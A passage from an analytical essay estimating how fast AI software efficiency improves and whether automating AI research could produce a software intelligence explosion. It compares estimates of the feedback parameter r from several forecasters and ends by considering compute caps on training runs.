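The developer terms are little evidence that companies with the most compute have the best methods. Compared with small developers, Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much from their compute, and 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, got about 23 times as much. Google got about 6 times as much and Meta about 5. Developers of larger models were less efficient on average, though the relationship was not statistically significant. This is a weak test because it includes only ten major developers and no data on experiment compute.

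For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the advantage is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The central estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times small developers' efficiency, but the data are consistent with anything from about a fifth to more than 500 times. These companies are the most likely to have valuable secrets, but the study can't determine how good their methods are.

The largest advantages may come from methods that companies have published. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by larger models, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. Both companies described their methods publicly. As with other forms of distillation, the count of the smaller models' training compute leaves out the larger models' compute.

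Models from the same company also differed greatly in efficiency. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. All the teams at a company could presumably use its best methods, so a gap this large must have other causes. Some models specialize in what the benchmark tests, some learn from larger models, and some of the compute figures are wrong. If these factors can produce a 41-fold difference within one company, they could also produce much of the 60-fold difference between companies.

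### Unpublished methods and fast followers

Published work may omit companies' best methods. Barnett's catalogue covers only open models, and companies have become more secretive since most of its innovations appeared. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. Fortune (2026) recounts a report that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and begun delaying some sensitive papers by six months. Stanford HAI counts 80 notable models from 2025 whose developers did not release the training code.

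Universities' share of recent innovations, though small, may still be overestimated because companies keep some methods secret. This secrecy could also hide a large contribution from compute, since the companies with the most to hide also have the most chips. But a secret method should still give its owner better models, so the speed at which other developers catch up somewhat limits how much companies can be hiding.

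Smaller developers have been catching up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models come mostly from companies, such as the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, that have less compute than the American leaders. If training compute grows about 4-fold a year and better methods make it 3 to 10 times as effective, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12- to 40-fold a year. A four-month lag then equals a 2- to 3-fold difference in effective compute. A follower training with a third of the leader's compute would need methods about as good as the leader's to stay that close.

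Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier. It used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 of the 5 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok 4, though Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative. Even if that figure were ten times too high, it would be hard to argue that xAI had much better methods than Moonshot.

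The average lag may understate the leaders' advantage, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. By the earlier calculation, a nine-month lag is equivalent to a 6- to 16-fold difference in effective compute. Larger training runs would explain part of that difference, but hidden methods could contribute more than the average lag suggests.

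Followers can also catch up by training on the leaders' outputs, reading what they publish or hiring their staff. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data reported by Fortune. These moves were between large companies, but they suggest that methods are hard to keep secret for long. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, which a comparison of public models leaves out.

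Fast catch-up is therefore reasonable evidence against large, lasting leads in method. It is much weaker evidence about who discovers new methods, because followers would also catch up quickly if a few companies with a lot of compute made most of the discoveries and everyone else copied them within months.

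## How the attribution changes the feedback parameter

The feedback parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, each doubling therefore takes twice as much work as the one before but the same amount of time. Successive doublings take less and less time if r is above 1, and more and more if it is below 1.

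Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Under the arithmetic in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last if researchers never duplicate one another's work. Each doubling therefore takes 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and 37% less time when r is 3. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year.

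Forecasters estimate r from past data because nobody can observe this loop until AI systems do the research. They divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of whatever input they think produced it, so the estimate depends on which input they choose.

### A worked example from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill start from an equation much like the one used earlier for experiment compute:

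dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F^λ

A is software efficiency and F is the combined research input. As before, θ is a constant and λ allows for duplicated work, while β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of θ · F^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if F^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so

λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of F)

Ho and Whitfill use a growth rate of 1.1 a year for software efficiency. The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 1.1 means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year. For the inputs, they use OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when staff grew by 0.85 a year and compute, estimated from the company's spending, grew by 1.3. Compute has a weight of two-thirds in F, and labour has a weight of one-third.

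Suppose labour deserves all the credit. Then F is just labour, and r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is enough for an explosion.

If experiment compute also contributed to algorithmic progress, F grew by (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85), or 1.15 doublings a year, and the ratio falls to 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Efficiency therefore doubles about 0.96 times when research effort and experiment compute both double. In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed, so doubling research effort raises F by only a third of a doubling, and r is about 0.32.

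If the first doubling took a month, software would become about a thousand times better within a year with an r of 0.96, but only about six times better with an r of 0.32.

Eth and Davidson point out that companies would probably keep adding hardware, and they think this could make an intelligence explosion more likely. By this equation, if r is 0.32, more hardware would speed up progress but would not make it keep accelerating. If chips for experiments and for running AI researchers both grew by 1.3 a year, efficiency growth would settle at about 1.8 a year after an initial burst, which is a sixfold gain each year instead of a threefold one.

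The inputs to the calculation are rough. The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share is 59%. Including equity in pay and counting only research staff raises the share to about 75%. Across that range, r with compute frozen is between 0.23 and 0.40. The weight of 0.4 implied by Greenblatt's guesses would give an r of 0.64, and r would reach 1 only if the weight were below about 0.16. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which the available estimates neither confirm nor rule out.

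OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Outside research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Using spending to measure compute makes r too high, because each dollar bought more computation every year and spending therefore understates the growth of compute.

The feedback parameter also depends on which experiments count. OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 a year, while the training compute of notable models grew by about 1.4, so the number of experiments it could run near the frontier hardly changed. If that number is the true input, its growth contributed nothing to past progress, and holding it constant would not slow progress. F then grew by only a third of 0.85, or 0.28 a year, the ratio λ/β is 3.9, and a third of that is 1.3. In that case, the figure that credits labour alone is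 correct, even though experiments matter a great deal. This holds only if extra effort can partly replace near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's second model is evidence that it can't.

### Subtracting the effect of larger training runs

F leaves out the size of the final training runs, so the calculation attributes to research whatever older methods gain from larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a figure for this effect, the growth of 63% a year measured against LSTMs, or 0.49 in logarithms. If 0.49 of the 1.1 came from larger training runs, 0.61 is left for research, and every estimate of r falls by about 45%. Crediting labour alone then gives an r of 0.72 instead of 1.3, so r is below 1 even under the assumption most favourable to an explosion. With credit shared and compute frozen, r is 0.18.

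This subtraction is valid only if the 1.1 also came from a comparison with something like an LSTM. The paper's figure is zero for a comparison with dense Transformers, so there would be nothing to subtract in that case. If a laboratory compares each new model with its own methods from the year before and finds threefold progress, that figure doesn't include the Transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, because both models are Transformers. Subtracting 0.49 would then remove discoveries that the laboratory really made.

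The 1.1 falls somewhere between these cases. It comes from Ho and colleagues' fit to models from 2012 to 2023, which mixes LSTMs and other older designs with Transformers. They attribute about 20% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% to it at 2023 compute levels. Ho and colleagues' yearly trend may include part of the difference, and the subtraction should remove that part. They also found that progress did not clearly slow after the Transformer came out, which could be explained by either a steady supply of new methods or the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs.

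Another reason for caution is that the 0.49 applies to only about six of the eleven years, because nobody could scale up Transformers before 2017. Averaged over the whole period, it is about 0.27, which would lower r by a quarter. But Ho and Whitfill apply the 1.1 to OpenAI's inputs from 2022 onwards, when developers were already scaling up Transformers, so the full 0.49 could still be right for those years.

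Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the correction is small if AI companies measure progress the way he guesses they do. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. The company would report a gain of about 3.3.

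Removing the effect of the larger run requires training a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then working out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the corrected gain is 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, this correction lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson made these numbers up to illustrate the method.

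Judging by the measured scaling exponents, the correction for a typical year could be even smaller. Tripling compute would increase the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro Transformer by only about 5%, because their exponents are so close, but it would increase the retro Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 43%. A company that compares its methods with last year's would therefore need a large correction only in a year with a change as large as the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

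Davidson's argument is convincing for companies' internal figures, but the published estimates of r mostly rely on historical trends. Davidson asks companies to release the data needed for the corrected comparison. Even that comparison would remove only amplification. A method that researchers discovered because they could try it in a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still count, although they might never have found it with compute frozen.

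### What faster progress does to r

The assumed rate of progress, 1.1, may also be too low. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, which is 2.3 in natural logarithms. Replacing 1.1 with 2.3 roughly doubles every estimate of r. Ho describes the increase as several-fold, which is too high if inputs grow at the same rate as before.

| Growth of software efficiency | All credit to labour | Credit shared, both inputs growing | Credit shared, compute frozen |
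|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year (1.1) | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3× a year, less 0.49 for larger runs | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 10× a year (2.3) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 10× a year, less 0.49 for larger runs | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.53 |

No value of r in the last column reaches 1. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for an explosion to happen on a fixed stock of chips. The weight matters much more at the faster rate of tenfold a year, where any weight below about 0.53 puts r above 1 and Greenblatt's 0.4 gives an r of about 1.3.

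Ho suspects progress may have sped up as developers put more into the later stages of training, so the tenfold figure is a poor guide to earlier years. In the years it covers, inputs may also have grown faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed.

### Where data belongs in the calculation

The effect of better data on r depends on how developers get the data. The people who choose and clean text at OpenAI are already in the staff figures, so their labour leaves r unchanged. Outside experts who write examples are also labour but are not in those figures. If including them raised the growth of labour from 0.85 to 1.1 a year, the estimate of r that attributes all progress to labour would fall from 1.3 to 1.

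Other improvements in data come from compute, such as when a large model writes training text for a smaller one. In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain, on a logarithmic scale. If all of that came from using ever more compute to produce data, freezing compute would end it. That would leave about 0.38 of the 1.1 a year, and r would be at most about 0.45 even if labour accounted for all of the remainder. This is an extreme case, because most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from existing web pages.

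Companies can also buy data, which makes it a third input alongside labour and compute. Greenblatt estimated that laboratories spend at least ten times as much on compute as on data. If inputs are weighted by spending, data gets about 6%. Assuming the quantity of data grew as fast as compute, freezing data as well as chips would lower r only from 0.32 to about 0.30. But losing the whole supply of an input could do serious harm even if it accounts for a small share of spending, as Patel's comparison with oil implied.

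Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data bottlenecks would slow the feedback loop without stopping it. It treats the amount of data as the smallest obstacle, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers have improved data mainly by extracting what people already know, through filtering, expert demonstrations and training tasks based on real software. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, people have no better knowledge to extract, so the systems have to construct higher-quality data themselves. Forethought thinks they could, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. The systems could also think for a long time to produce better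 examples than any in their training data.

New methods also create a problem that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough as long as models need many examples to learn a concept. AI systems could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods that AI invents.

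Forethought argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount. If each step would have been shorter than the last, it still is when every step takes 50% longer. In the equation above, this slowdown lowers θ and leaves λ/β alone, so r doesn't change. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an explosion takes.

The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays constant. If each generation needs more compute than the last to construct better data, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster, so β rises and r falls. Forethought acknowledges that constructing data would take scarce compute. Its best evidence that this is manageable is that data in many areas has been approaching the level of top experts, possibly without any slowdown in software progress, but that doesn't show what happens well beyond that level.

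A related objection is that AI systems would still lack data on most jobs outside AI research. Forethought expects them to develop a way of learning that needs no more examples than people do. It argues that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. For example, the same training method works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go.

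### How the forecasters disagree

Eth and Davidson started with estimates that credit progress to researchers. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. They raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out many improvements in what models can do. Then they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers with fixed hardware could run fewer experiments and could not look for easy discoveries at new scales of compute.

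Forethought's 2025 paper on the speed of an explosion turns these corrections into a sequence.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Discoveries get harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

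Forethought's paper puts the probability that r is above 1 at about 60%. The most questionable step in its estimate is the small reduction from 4 to 3. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, giving experiment compute part of the credit and then holding that compute fixed lowers r from 1.3 to 0.32, a reduction of three-quarters. The same proportional reduction would lower Forethought's 4 to about 1, and the last two steps would bring it to around 0.4. Forethought makes a smaller correction because it thinks the most important experiments are near the frontier, and their number has not grown. The 60% estimate therefore depends heavily on that view.

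The reduction in r from 3 to 1.7 is an early attempt to correct for scale dependence. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability in image recognition halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method, which does not fix the level of ability, gave a halving time of 9 months. Multiplying r by 9/16 lowers it by 44%, almost exactly the reduction implied by the LSTM comparison. This agreement is encouraging because the two reductions come from different data, though the two image-recognition estimates differ in more than whether they fix the level of ability.

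The last step assumes that software could still improve by about ten orders of magnitude. Part of the argument for this is that, by the Chinchilla rule, the human brain gets far too little experience for its size. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts this argument because it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If software is closer to its limits than assumed, r falls sooner.

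Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and, according to Forethought's 2025 paper, doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. An r of 0.32 would have roughly that effect in practice, since a tenfold improvement would take more than three years even if the first doubling took one month.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts aren't limited to explosions on a fixed stock of chips, so they are only indirect evidence of what either thinks r is.

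In February 2026, Ho became more sceptical of an explosion after considering both the faster rate of progress and the role of growing training runs. Ho still thinks the obstacles are too weak to rule one out, and gives perhaps a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Researchers could find many scale-invariant methods, or a few that give huge gains at today's scale. Ho suspects this is hard, because otherwise somebody would have found them already. That inference is reasonable for human researchers but, as Ho acknowledges, weaker for a much larger number of very capable AI systems.

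The table of estimates above does not by itself support Ho's change of mind. With both corrections, r is higher than with neither, because the increase from 1.1 to 2.3 is larger than the 0.49 subtracted. The corrections would cancel out if larger training runs accounted for 1.2 of the 2.3, or about half of all progress. This is possible, particularly if reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, but nobody has measured it. Ho also notes that better data may depend less on scale, so developers might make rapid progress just by building better training tasks.

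Davidson's published views changed in the other direction. In the September essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson wrote that if algorithmic progress were half as fast with training compute fixed, r would halve, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. By late November, Davidson thought the effect was probably small. Both views are consistent with the same facts about the Transformer, because the first assumes a large reduction and the second concerns how companies would measure it.

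Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely, according to Forethought's notes. If different methods become available at different levels of compute, past progress is a weaker guide to the future. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, there might be many methods to discover that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. Forethought's reasons for expecting more room for improvement at larger scales are mostly analogies. For example, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can.

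Greater uncertainty raises the chance of an explosion only if the best guess for r is below 1. Suppose the best guess is 0.32, and one standard deviation is a factor of 2 in either direction. The chance that r is above 1 is then about 5%. If scale dependence doubles the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, so that one standard deviation is a factor of 4, the chance rises to about 21%. If the best guess is 1.2, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the chance toward 50%.

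### Whether a cap on training runs would slow algorithmic progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that limits on compute, including regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. The size of the effect depends on how much past progress came from amplification. Under the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need a 500-fold efficiency gain to match today's largest pretraining runs, which use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency kept growing at 1.1 a year in natural log units, or about threefold, this would take less than six years. If 0.49 of that 1.1 came from larger runs and was lost under the cap, it would take about ten. Forethought's estimate that efficiency would double every 13 months at a fixed scale also gives about ten years.

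A very low cap would probably slow progress more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's law.

Under such a cap, laboratories with more chips could still run more small experiments, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that these would produce many useful methods. Freezing the total stock of chips would have a larger effect if experiment compute accounts for much of the progress. With people doing the research and their numbers still growing by 0.85 a year, the shared-credit calculation implies that efficiency growth would gradually fall from 1.1 to about 0.27 a year, a gain of around 30% a year instead of 200%. If labour accounted for all the progress, freezing chips would not change the rate.

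AI systems that do research would make a compute cap much harder to keep effective. If r is above 1 with compute fixed, software could improve so fast that a limit in FLOP would soon allow models far more capable than intended. Eth and Davidson therefore want regulators to monitor companies' research progress and test the most powerful systems they use internally. With an r of 0.32, the cap would remain effective for longer, but automating research could still cause a burst of progress before improvements slowed.
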